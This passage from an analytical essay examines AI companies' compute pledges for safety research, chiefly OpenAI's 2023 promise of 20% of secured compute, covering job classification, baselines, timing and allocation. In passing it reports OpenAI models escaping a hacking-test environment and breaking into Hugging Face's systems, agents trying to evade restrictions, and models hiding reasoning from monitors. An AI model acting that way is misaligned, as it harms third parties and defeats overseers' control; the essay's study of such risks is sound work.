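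- Narrow safety activities stay outside so that a company under a limit can put its remaining compute into making AI safer. Judging by the word "narrow", safety work that improves a model across the board would remain capabilities work.
- Narrow product development stays outside too. This would presumably cover building an app around an existing model.

If the boundaries prove too hard to enforce, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exception for safety, the one for products, or both. Without the safety exception, a safety share calculated from their classification would be zero at every company, however much safety research it did.

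They decide which classification mistakes to tolerate, because they think the boundary is too fuzzy to identify which jobs really will improve capabilities. They consider counting harmless work as capabilities a much smaller error than failing to count work that speeds up AI. They also think it's unimportant how a job is classified if it takes very little compute.

That second allowance suits a limit on capabilities better than a safety share. In Larsen and Dean's example, a job that uses 1% of the fleet hardly changes the 64% share for capabilities research, but it equals a quarter of the 4% share for other research.

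Larsen and Dean use a blunter rule, which counts a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities. Their main examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running the internal inference that supports these.

However, their definitions of the individual categories are less strict. Non-capabilities R&D may have "minimal" side effects on capabilities, and internal inference counts as safety if it has no "significant" ones. A safety study that produced one useful hint for the company's training team would fail the test of "any" effect but probably pass the other two. Larsen and Dean admit there are many edge cases, but say the exact line matters little as long as a company can't use its non-capabilities compute in ways that greatly improve its models.

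This is reasonable for a limit, because work outside the limit only has to be harmless, but less reasonable for a pledge, where the work is supposed to achieve something. Larsen and Dean use "safety research" and "non-capabilities R&D" as names for the same category, but the survey of office workers would be non-capabilities R&D without being safety research. Their rule also depends partly on a job's purpose. A failed attempt to speed up pre-training had no effect on capabilities, but it still counts as capabilities research because it was plainly meant to improve algorithms.

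### Hard cases

Training from human feedback can combine safety work with work that makes a model more useful. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well. Developers use this method to teach a chatbot to refuse to help a poisoner, but also to answer clearly and follow instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. Kaplan describes the reinforcement-learning stage as teaching models to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless.

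When a reinforcement learning stage mixes safety tasks with others, a company could divide the compute by counting tasks, but tasks differ greatly in length. Suppose a tenth of them concern honesty or harmlessness and take 500 tokens (word fragments that a model reads and writes) each, while the rest are science and coding tasks that take 10,000 each. The safety tasks are then 10% of the tasks but only 0.6% of the text generated. The lower figure is nearer to the share of compute, since generating text takes up much of the compute in reinforcement learning. It may still understate what the company has done for safety, because training on short honesty tasks can change how the model behaves on the long ones.

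Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are easier to separate from other work because they run as distinct jobs, such as testing whether a model could break into computer systems. These tests measure how dangerous a model is but don't make it less dangerous. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes "safety progress", the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, from "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast the danger. Evaluations should count toward a promise of compute for safety in general, but they wouldn't count toward a promise of compute for solving alignment.

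Evaluations can affect what a company does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests of an unreleased model called Astra gave such strong results that the company couldn't rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), this was one of two events that led OpenAI to pause some of its training. The other was an evaluation that went wrong in July, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

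If jobs are classified by their effect, whether a hacking evaluation counts as safety research depends on how the testers run it and how the company later uses it. Only asking the model questions does not make it more capable. Training it on hacking first, to find out the most it could do, makes it better at hacking. If the company later uses the test problems for training, the evaluation counts as capabilities research.

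Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, raises a similar problem. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within about 18 months. Examples include detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and tracing its cause. This work is clearly safety research if judged by its purpose. But the team also studies how training shapes a model's behaviour, and a developer who understands why a model goes wrong can often make it more useful as well as safer. A single finding that improved capabilities could disqualify the project under a rule against "any" capability benefit.

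The methods' results differ most for an automated alignment researcher of the kind OpenAI planned in 2023. To build one, a company has to train a model that can design experiments, write code and interpret results. The same model could improve the company's next product, so its training is capabilities work when classified by effect, but safety work when classified by purpose, if the company really is building it to do alignment research. Running the finished system is easier to classify, because one can look at which problems it works on. Larsen and Dean would have companies record which agent launched each job and what jobs it launched in turn, so that the hours an agent spends on alignment can be labelled separately from the hours it spends making chatbots faster.

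Running safeguard classifiers isn't research, even though they have an obvious safety purpose and no obvious capability benefit. A company that doubled its traffic would roughly double the compute it uses to run them without learning anything new. Developing a better classifier is research, and it usually takes far less compute than running one on every message.

Companies also monitor their own AI agents, for example to catch one that tries to get around its restrictions. Again, inventing a monitor counts as research, while running it every day is part of operations. In August 2026 OpenAI put the cost of running one at 20%, by coincidence.

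### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

OpenAI announced the monitoring together with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. During the pause, it strengthened its research systems and ran its own attacks on them to find weaknesses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned reinforcement-learning runs stayed on hold afterward, while smaller training jobs, evaluations and product work continued.

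Constantin reports that OpenAI's new system, which monitors the riskiest work, adds about 20% to the compute that work uses. The 20% is relative to the monitored work, not to OpenAI's whole fleet or its R&D compute. For every 100 chip-hours of risky training, OpenAI needs about 20 more for monitoring, so monitoring uses about 17% of the combined 120 chip-hours.

How much of the company's compute this takes depends on how much work the system covers:

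| Compute used by the covered work | Compute used by monitoring |
|---|---|
| 5% of the fleet | 1% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 83% (everything else the fleet does) | 17% |

The last row gives the upper limit. Monitoring would use less than 20% of OpenAI's compute even if the company monitored every job on every chip. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the monitoring system, so it bears the cost itself, but we can't tell from this which row is most accurate.

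None of these figures is the share of compute used for safety research either. Monitoring takes more compute as the amount of dangerous work grows. If OpenAI doubled its risky training from 10% of the fleet to 20%, monitoring would rise from 2% to 4%, and a company that counted monitoring as safety research could report that it had doubled part of its safety effort.

The monitoring system is hard to classify by its effect on capabilities. A monitor doesn't make a model more capable, but OpenAI said it had slowed its training to meet standards for alignment, security and monitoring, so better monitoring will help allow the training to speed up again. If "any positive effect on capabilities" is taken literally, the monitor counts as capabilities compute. That seems perverse, and a separate line for monitoring avoids the problem. The smaller training jobs and evaluations that OpenAI ran to test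 its safeguards have a much better claim to be safety research than the monitoring itself, because they were experiments with a safety purpose.

### A strict rule or a generous one

The case for a strict rule is that companies will have strong reasons to cheat. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that a company could deceive auditors about how it uses the compute they can see, or do forbidden work on compute they can't see. Under a cap on AI R&D, which Lifland sets at 10% of compute as an example, a company could do more capabilities work by labelling some of it as safety. Larsen and Dean list this misclassification among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because it can happen without anyone intending to deceive. For example, managers who know that safety projects get chips more easily will tend to see their own projects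 as safety work.

Under a broad definition of safety research, a company could easily claim a large safety share. Nearly any improvement to a chatbot makes it more reliable in some respect, and reliability sounds like safety. The company could, for example, count all its training from human feedback, the process that makes its product sellable.

A strict definition would penalise safety work with the most capable models, which is often the work most likely to help the company as well. Some of this work can't be done on smaller models. Lindsey reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This worries people who read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and they can't study the ability in a small model that lacks it. If such research didn't count towards a required percentage, a company would be better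 off giving its safety staff toy models and harmless questions.

The strict rule doesn't forbid the experiment. Under a cap, the company could still run it using some of its capabilities allowance, but the experiment would then compete for scarce computing hours with the company's most valuable commercial work, and would probably lose in most cases. Westover and Sheffield accept errors in this direction because they want to slow AI down, and they are probably right to do so for that purpose. But a safety pledge has a different aim, and if the rule drives researchers away from the most useful experiments, the company can keep its pledge to the letter while getting less safety research out of it.

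A rule that excludes every job that advances capabilities would still count a pointless experiment as safety research. A pledge therefore needs a criterion for a job's purpose, even if it also has one for the job's effect on capabilities.

### One week at a hypothetical lab

A hypothetical company's fleet supplies 100 million H100-equivalent-hours in a week, about what 600,000 H100s would provide. The company divides this compute much as in Larsen and Dean's example. R&D uses 68 million hours, customers 21 million, safeguard classifiers 4 million, and monitoring of internal agents 2 million. The remaining 5 million are idle.

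The safety team runs experiments on small models, does interpretability work on the company's newest model, and trains an automated alignment researcher. The interpretability work happens to expose a training fault, and the model writes better code once engineers fix it. A security team runs the dangerous-capability evaluations and keeps the test problems away from everyone who trains models. The post-training team handles human feedback.

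| R&D job | Hours used (millions) | Counted by team | Counted by purpose | Counted by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety experiments on small models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interpretability on the newest model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Training an automated alignment researcher | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Training from human feedback | 6 | 0 | 0 or 6 | 0 |
| All other R&D | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
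| Total | 68 | 6 | 7 or 13 | 2 |
| Share of R&D | | 8.8% | 10% or 19% | 2.9% |

The company could use the same job records to support a claim that nearly a fifth of its research compute goes to safety or a claim that less than 3% does. If it added monitoring and the safeguard classifiers to both the safety compute and the total, the share would be 26%.

The lab could also raise its share without doing any more for safety. If the post-training team started reporting to the head of safety, the share by team would double to 18%. If the interpretability researchers spent their 2 million hours on a small model instead of the newest one, where their work wouldn't benefit capabilities, the share by effect would double to 5.9%. Their research would probably be worth less, though.

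A better disclosure would list mixed-purpose work separately. This company would report 2 million hours of safety research with no capability benefit, 11 million hours of mixed work and 55 million hours of everything else, and it would name the large jobs in the mixed group. Readers could then see that training from human feedback accounts for 6 million of the 11 million mixed hours, and decide how much of it to count as safety research.

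## Compute "secured to date" and spread over four years

A company can keep a promise to give safety research 20% of its compute and still end up giving it 2%, if the promise applies only to the compute it had on one past date and its total compute then grows quickly for a few years. This can happen even when the company and its critics agree about which jobs are safety research.

A fixed baseline stays at the level the company set on one date, even as its compute grows. A moving baseline is the company's fleet of chips at any given moment, so the company owes more compute each time it adds chips. The difference matters at OpenAI because its compute has been tripling every year.

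### What "secured" included

OpenAI's phrase "secured to date" suggests a fixed baseline but doesn't specify what compute it includes. About two weeks after the announcement, 80,000 Hours asked Leike a sceptical listener's question about whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than in alignment. Wiblin added that 20% of the compute secured so far might be small compared with the compute of later years.

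Leike said the figure covered everything OpenAI then had access to or had "put purchase orders in for". This definition comes from an interview, not the pledge itself, but Leike co-led the work and presumably knew what OpenAI had agreed to. The definition keeps the baseline fixed, because it counts only orders that existed in July 2023, but makes it larger than the compute OpenAI was already running, possibly much larger.

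The compute a company commits to securing can far exceed the compute it is running. In January 2025, when its fleet ran on about 0.6 GW, OpenAI committed to securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). A fifth of 10 GW is 2 GW, more than OpenAI's entire fleet ran on at the end of 2025.

OpenAI hasn't published what it had on order in July 2023. Since it rents nearly all its chips, "purchase orders" presumably meant reserved cloud capacity. OpenAI's chief financial officer wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that securing compute takes commitments made years in advance, so OpenAI had probably ordered part of its 2024 fleet by the time of the pledge. But Friar also wrote that OpenAI had relied on a single provider three years earlier and now used several, so chips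 from the newer providers were presumably not in the baseline.

Leike rejected the listener's comparison with capabilities. He said the pledge should be compared with OpenAI's earlier investment in alignment, and that it raised that investment by much more than a factor of three. That may well have been true, and it would have been a big change for the researchers involved, but it doesn't address how alignment compared with capabilities. If alignment research received a constant 0.04 GW while the fleet grew from 0.2 to 1.9 GW, the rest of OpenAI would go from using four times as much compute as alignment to using 46 times as much.

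Leike also expected that the researchers could get more than the 20% if they had a good plan for using the extra compute. He seems to have thought of the figure as a minimum, but OpenAI did not promise any compute beyond it.

Other people read the announcement in different ways that summer. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described a fixed amount, "20% of today's secured computing power". On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under a link to the announcement welcomed "20% of current compute", which is also fixed but leaves out chips already on order. The South China Morning Post wrote of a fifth of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". This wording makes the four years the period in which OpenAI secures the compute, so it seems to include chips that OpenAI had yet to order. In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should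 Pause Instead*, an opinion piece for The Information, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira gave no date. He wrote that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of its compute resources to the new team, which most readers would take as a fifth of whatever OpenAI had at the time.

In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that 20% of compute secured to date is not 20% of future compute, because the total was bound to grow. He still thought the amount far exceeded anyone's expectations. A reader disagreed about what the 20% referred to, and was fairly sure that OpenAI meant 20% of all the compute it would have over the next four years, unless it ended up with more than it then projected.

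Under Leike's definition, both could be right. If OpenAI had already ordered every chip it would use until mid-2027, a fifth of its secured compute would also be a fifth of its future compute. The fewer of those chips it had ordered, the smaller the first amount would be relative to the second. OpenAI's fleet grew more than ninefold in the next two years, partly through providers it hadn't been using in 2023, so its orders in July 2023 very probably covered only a small part of the compute it later used.

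### How a fixed share shrinks

The effect of growth on a fixed baseline is easy to calculate. If a company promises a share *p* of a baseline *C₀*, and its fleet at a later time *t* is *C(t)*, the promised compute makes up this share of the later fleet:

*p × C₀ ÷ C(t)*

Friar put OpenAI's compute at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, which Epoch AI takes as year-end figures. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 GW, which is 6.7% of the 2024 figure and 2.1% of the 2025 figure.

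We don't know how much OpenAI's orders as of July 2023 would add to the baseline, but 0.6 GW is a useful figure to test. It assumes that OpenAI had already ordered everything it would be running at the end of 2024.

| Baseline | Compute owed | Share of end-2023 fleet | Share of end-2024 fleet | Share of end-2025 fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.2 GW | 0.04 GW | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| Fixed at 0.6 GW | 0.12 GW | 60% | 20% | 6.3% |
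| Moving with the fleet | 0.04, then 0.12, then 0.38 GW | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Counting the orders triples the amount of compute owed. If the fleet triples every year, the promised compute as a share of the fleet halves about every seven and a half months, whatever the baseline. Including the orders therefore means the share falls to any given level only a year later.

The 60% in the table looks strange because most of the chips in that baseline had not arrived by the end of 2023. OpenAI could hardly have given alignment 60% of the chips it was running then. If "secured" included orders, the company had to phase the compute in as the chips arrived, which may innocently explain the phrase "over the next four years".

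A baseline of 0.2 GW is probably a little high if orders don't count, since the pledge came six months before the end of 2023. If the fleet was already tripling yearly, it ran on about 0.12 GW in July, and a fifth of that would be 1.2% of the 2025 fleet. Because of rounding, a disclosed 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, which puts a fifth of it between 1.6% and 2.6% of the 2025 fleet.

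The decline has presumably continued. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If its power capacity also triples, to 5.7 GW, a fifth of the 0.2 GW baseline will be 0.7% of the fleet by the end of 2026, and a fifth of the 0.6 GW baseline will be 2.1%.

These percentages are shares of electrical power, and newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew 3.2-fold in gigawatts during 2025 but 4.5-fold in H100-equivalents. A fifth of the end-2024 fleet, about 77,000 H100-equivalents, was therefore equal to 6.3% of OpenAI's power a year later but 4.4% of its computing capacity.

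The result for the smaller baseline depends on which chips OpenAI had in 2023. An A100 draws about 926 watts, including its share of the data centre's other computing equipment, so 0.04 GW would run about 43,000 A100s. At 8-bit precision, an A100 is about 0.315 times as fast as an H100, so these chips would equal about 13,600 H100s, or 0.8% of the end-2025 fleet. If the 0.04 GW had run only H100s, the figure would be 1.6%.

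OpenAI could also have treated the promise as a fixed amount of power and replaced the chips as better ones came out. The same 0.04 GW would run enough GB200s to equal about 48,000 H100s, or 2.8% of the end-2025 fleet. A baseline fixed in power still grows in computing capacity as chips improve, so the researchers' share of the fleet would fall much more slowly than if they kept their old chips.

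With a fixed baseline, a company knows in advance how much compute it is promising, and doesn't have to guess how much it will have in 2027 or what customers will need by then. A fixed amount is also arguably closer to what researchers need, since an experiment doesn't become less informative when the company opens another data centre. But the percentage is misleading if people use it to judge the company's priorities years later, because a fifth of the compute secured at the time of the promise becomes a smaller share of the total as the company adds more.

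### Four possible totals

Knowing the baseline doesn't tell us how much compute OpenAI promised, because a fifth of a fleet is a capacity, and the amount of computing it provides depends on how long the chips run. "Over the next four years" could mean that a fifth of the chips would work on alignment for all four years, or that OpenAI would provide a fixed amount, such as a fifth of one year's computing, in instalments over that period.

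In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked what would happen if the researchers used up the 20%, and Leike answered without correcting him. This weakly suggests that the 20% was a single quantity of compute, since researchers can't use up a standing share of the chips. However, people speak loosely in interviews.

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that, according to a person familiar with the team's work, there was never a clear metric for calculating the 20%. OpenAI apparently never told the team whether it meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or a variable amount, such as 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk of the commitment in the fourth.

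To compare these readings, suppose a fleet supplies 1 unit of computing in the first year and triples each year, supplying 3, 9 and 27 units in the next three years, for a total of 40. This is close to OpenAI's pattern, with disclosed year-end figures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 GW. The pledge's four years run from July to July, so these figures fall in the middle of the first three.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all 40 units |
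|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's fleet | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 8 | 20% |
| A fifth of the first year's fleet, kept running | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2% |
| 5% of the first year's fleet, every year | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| The same total, mostly in year four | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.5% |

The largest total is 40 times the smallest. Most of the difference comes from the baseline, since a fifth of each year's fleet adds up to ten times as much compute as a fifth of the first year's fleet kept running. The remaining factor of four depends on whether the commitment is a standing capacity or a single quantity. "20% each year for four years" could describe either of the top two rows, depending on whether the 20% applies to the 2023 fleet or to each year's fleet.

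If counting orders raised the baseline from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW, the figures in the lower three rows would triple, though not all of that compute could arrive in the first year. The top row wouldn't change, because its moving baseline already counts chips when they arrive.

Leike called the compute "really a lot" in 2023, and he had reason to, even on the smallest reading. If one unit is 0.2 GW for a year, then 0.2 units is 0.04 GW for a year, or 27,500 chip-years if all the chips were H100s. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That many operations takes about 8,000 H100 chip-years, so the smallest total is enough for more than three runs of that size, or about 1.7 if the chips were A100s.

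The wording fits the second and third rows best. "Compute we've secured to date" rules out the top row unless OpenAI had already ordered the compute for years of growth. The second row seems to me the more natural reading of dedicating a fifth of one's compute to a problem for four years, but a company accountant could defend the third.

### Compute that arrives late

The two smallest readings have equal totals but differ in how soon a team could detect a shortfall. On the 5% schedule, a team can tell after one year whether the company is keeping its word. On the last schedule, a team that has received 1% a year for three years has received everything due so far, whether or not the company intends to deliver the rest, so nobody can show a shortfall until the window closes in July 2027.

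Growth also lets a company catch up quickly at the end. OpenAI's entire end-2025 fleet could supply the smallest total, 0.04 GW for a year, in about eight days. With a 0.6 GW baseline, it would take 23 days. In practice, OpenAI would spread the work over months, and alignment researchers would struggle to think of enough useful experiments to occupy every chip. Even so, a company could supply almost none of the promised compute for three and a half years and still truthfully say that it can keep its promise.

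Compute that arrived late in the four years would also be less useful for OpenAI's goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence by mid-2027. Results from the first year could shape the experiments of the next three, but the work was supposed to be nearly finished by the last year, which would leave little time to use new results in further experiments. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he would ideally have the problem solved far in advance of needing the solution.

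### A model of early and late safety compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to estimate the value of early safety research by modeling one AI company that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. Compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company devotes half of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI is 75%.

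The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed the division of compute. The model's risk figures follow from these judgements, so they are not forecasts.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies all later danger by *e⁻ˢ*. The stock grows each month by

*0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%))*

Half of the learning at the normal pace needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns from studying the models it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety share only doubles that half. Gan chose 0.086 so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, which is again a judgement based on the AI Futures Project's example.

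With a safety share of 5%, the stock reaches 1.55 after 18 months, and the danger is then 21% of what it would be without any safety knowledge. With a share of 14.8%, the stock reaches 2.1 and the danger falls to 12%.

Gan then compares ways of timing the extra safety compute. In each case, capabilities research keeps its half and the extra compute comes from customers, who lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period.

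| Safety share over the takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

Raising the share to a constant 14.8% lowers the risk by 17 percentage points. Moving the extra compute forward lowers it by up to 7 more points without affecting customers further. Under Gan's assumptions, the two-stage plan switches at about month 12 and uses roughly 5% less safety compute in total than the constant share.

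Early compute does better mainly because knowledge protects only against danger that is still to come, and at full speed three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the climb in capability. Early compute also takes less away from customers, because each percentage point comes from a smaller fleet running weaker models.

Early compute has a smaller advantage when the starting risk is lower. If the risk starts at 25%, a constant share reduces it to 16.3% and the stepped plan reduces it to 13.8%.

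The main version of the model rests on a strong assumption that matters a great deal for pledges like OpenAI's. It assumes that learning depends on safety's share of the fleet, however large the fleet is. The fleet grows eightfold over the 18 months, so a chip at the start does as much for safety as eight chips at the end, which favours early compute. Gan also considers a version in which the part of learning that needs compute grows with the square root of the fleet. In that version, the fleet's growth favours neither early nor late compute, but the argument about danger still to come remains.

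Gan's model also starts at a different time from OpenAI's pledge. Its takeoff period begins with AI that can automate coding, which was clearly some way off in July 2023. If that milestone falls in the last year of OpenAI's four-year window, compute spent then would still come early in Gan's takeoff period. The model is a good argument against waiting once AI has begun to speed up its own development, but it is much less useful for judging whether OpenAI should have spent its alignment compute in 2023 or in 2026.

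### The case for waiting

The simplest argument for providing compute later is that it costs less, but who benefits depends on whether the commitment is fixed in dollars or in compute. According to Epoch AI, renting an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and had fallen to a little over $2 during 2024, so a safety team with a fixed dollar budget could buy much more by waiting. OpenAI promised compute rather than money. If that quantity is fixed, the company keeps the savings from delay, and the researchers get the same number of operations later.

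Delay helps the researchers only if the company gives them more compute in return, which a growing fleet would let it do. In the example of the tripling fleet, 1% of the fourth year's compute is 0.27 units, which is more than the 5% schedule supplies over all four years. A company that couldn't spare a fifth of its chips in 2023 might have offered 2% of its 2027 fleet with little difficulty, and the researchers would have ended up with more. This is an argument for a low percentage of a moving baseline, but OpenAI chose a high percentage of a fixed one.

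A better argument for waiting is that the research wasn't ready for so much compute. Leike told 80,000 Hours that none of the existing alignment methods were really ready to run at scale, and that researchers had a problem to solve first. Giving a fifth of the company's compute to methods that don't work yet would mostly waste it.

Early models were also too weak for some of the research. In the LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's announcement, Leike explained that when OpenAI tried using language models to help people evaluate other models' work, the models weren't good enough for much beyond writing critiques. Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, regretted working on a related approach with GPT-3 because it was premature. The approach breaks a hard task into pieces that are easier to check, and GPT-3 wasn't capable enough for it. More compute wouldn't have fixed that, because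 the researchers needed a better model.

Leike's plan for an automated alignment researcher gives the strongest reason to save compute for later. He said on AXRP that once such a system exists, adding more of them only takes buying more GPUs. He thought automating 99% to 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research could multiply its output by a hundred or a thousand. If that is even roughly right, a GPU-hour used after the system exists is worth far more than one used before.

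Gan's model can be used to test this argument. In the model, safety research should still come early, relative to customers' use of compute, unless a month of safety work at a given share becomes more than 3.16 times as productive over the takeoff period. Even a larger rise may not justify waiting, because the gain also has to outweigh the danger that passes in the meantime. Gan tried a threefold rise, which falls just short of the threshold. A hundredfold rise would easily exceed it, but Gan measures knowledge by how much it reduces danger, while Leike was talking about research output, and a hundred times as many alignment papers would not make AI a hundred times safer.

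Someone also has to build the automated researcher and find out whether people can trust it before the late compute is any use. OpenAI's plan included deliberately training misaligned models to test its methods, which takes compute from early on. The case for waiting therefore supports giving the researchers most of the compute in the later years, but not giving them almost nothing in the first three.

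A company that thinks safety research needs more compute in later years could publish a rising schedule with a minimum for each year. Under the smallest reading of OpenAI's pledge, which totals 0.2 units, the schedule might be 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 units. Outsiders could then ask after a year whether the first 0.02 had arrived. If the fleet tripled every year, the researchers' annual compute would quadruple between the first and fourth years, while their share of the fleet would fall from 2% to 0.3%.

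## Why compute allocated differs from compute used

A published yearly minimum would let outsiders ask whether the promised compute had arrived, but chips can arrive at a data centre and never run a safety experiment. Allocation is the compute a group has the right to use, and use is the compute its jobs consume. A promised chip passes through seven stages before it does useful arithmetic, and compute can be lost at each stage.

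| Stage | How compute goes missing | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | The company never turns its percentage into a quantity | Executives |
| Ordered | The contracts cover too few chips, or lapse | The company and its suppliers; investors, in part |
| Delivered | Chips come late, or wait for installation, power or cooling | The data centre's operator; outsiders, roughly, from satellite images |
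| Budgeted to a group | Leadership grants less than the company promised | Leadership and the group |
| Available in the job queue | More urgent jobs go first, or the free chips don't suit the job | Staff who run the cluster; researchers who are waiting |
| Occupied by a job | The group has nothing ready to run | Anyone with the job records |
| Doing useful arithmetic | Jobs wait for data, crash or repeat work | Engineers who monitor the chips |

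### From order to data centre

Outsiders can get some idea of what an AI company has ordered from its suppliers' filings. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed $22 billion of contracts it signed with OpenAI in 2025. These filings don't show which of OpenAI's teams will get the chips.

Orders can also fall through. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that in June 2026 Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. If SpaceX missed the 30 September delivery date, Google could cancel after a one-month grace period. Leike's definition of secured compute includes purchase orders, so a baseline that uses it might count such chips from the day of signing even if they never arrive.

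Delivered hardware also takes time to install. CoreWeave used to need about three months after delivery to start earning money from new hardware, but by late 2025 it needed only weeks. New chip generations can take longer to install. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 servers for months after cloud companies received them.

A site's announced capacity can far exceed what it can run. In January 2026 Elon Musk presented Colossus 2, a data centre near Memphis, as a one-gigawatt site with 550,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI found cooling for only 350 MW, according to 3DTested. Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 chips were running there that month, so an allocation of a fifth of the announced chips would have required all of them.

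After delivery, outsiders, even invited evaluators, depend on what the company lets them see. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, saw internal data as an invited evaluator for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, but METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who will monitor its compute allocation, among other things.

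### How a lab rations its chips

AI companies don't have enough chips for everything they want to do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company was so short of compute in 2026 that it cancelled its video generator, Sora. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a video in which Brockman complained that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to invest in research.

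OpenAI divides its research compute through budgets that it reassesses every quarter, according to Kahn's reporting for Fortune. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that he and a colleague rank about 300 projects every one to two months. He said allocating compute is one way OpenAI tells its 500 researchers its priorities. Some researchers try to get around the ranking, and Chen mentioned "backroom deals" for GPUs.

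OpenAI's researchers can ask for "flex" compute, which is GPU capacity beyond their group's budget, when a new project can't wait for the next budget. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The sources also said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Fortune, and OpenAI didn't comment.

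The team probably had experiments waiting when its requests were refused, since a group that can't use its existing budget has little reason to ask for more. If Kahn's sources are right that the team's total budget never came near 20%, most of the shortfall came from the budget leadership set rather than from how the researchers used their chips.

A company can protect a kind of work from this process by reserving a minimum amount of compute for it. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said the company does this for developing models, even when it makes customers harder to serve, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. A safety pledge only constrains a company if it works in the same way. If managers can revise the amount each quarter according to what else needs chips, safety research still has to compete with other work for the compute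 it was promised.

Even a group with a large compute budget may have to wait to use it. A program called a scheduler decides which job runs next, usually by priority, and a large job can't start until all the chips it needs are available at once. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) summarises a study of Alibaba's clusters that found plenty of idle GPUs. But many of them were scattered across different machines, lacked the CPUs that a job also needs, or were reserved.

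Available chips can also be poorly suited to a particular job. Tom's Hardware reported that the mix of chips in SpaceX's older Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, made it inefficient for training the company's Grok models, and that Anthropic uses it to run finished models instead.

Many clusters let urgent jobs interrupt less important ones. An interrupted job restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress, and has to repeat everything since. A job that saves its progress every four hours loses two hours of work on average when it is interrupted at a random time. With one interruption a day and half an hour to restart, it loses about a tenth of its running time, plus the time it spends waiting for chips. A group with 1,000 chips at the lowest priority may therefore get much less done than one with 800 chips that nobody can take away.

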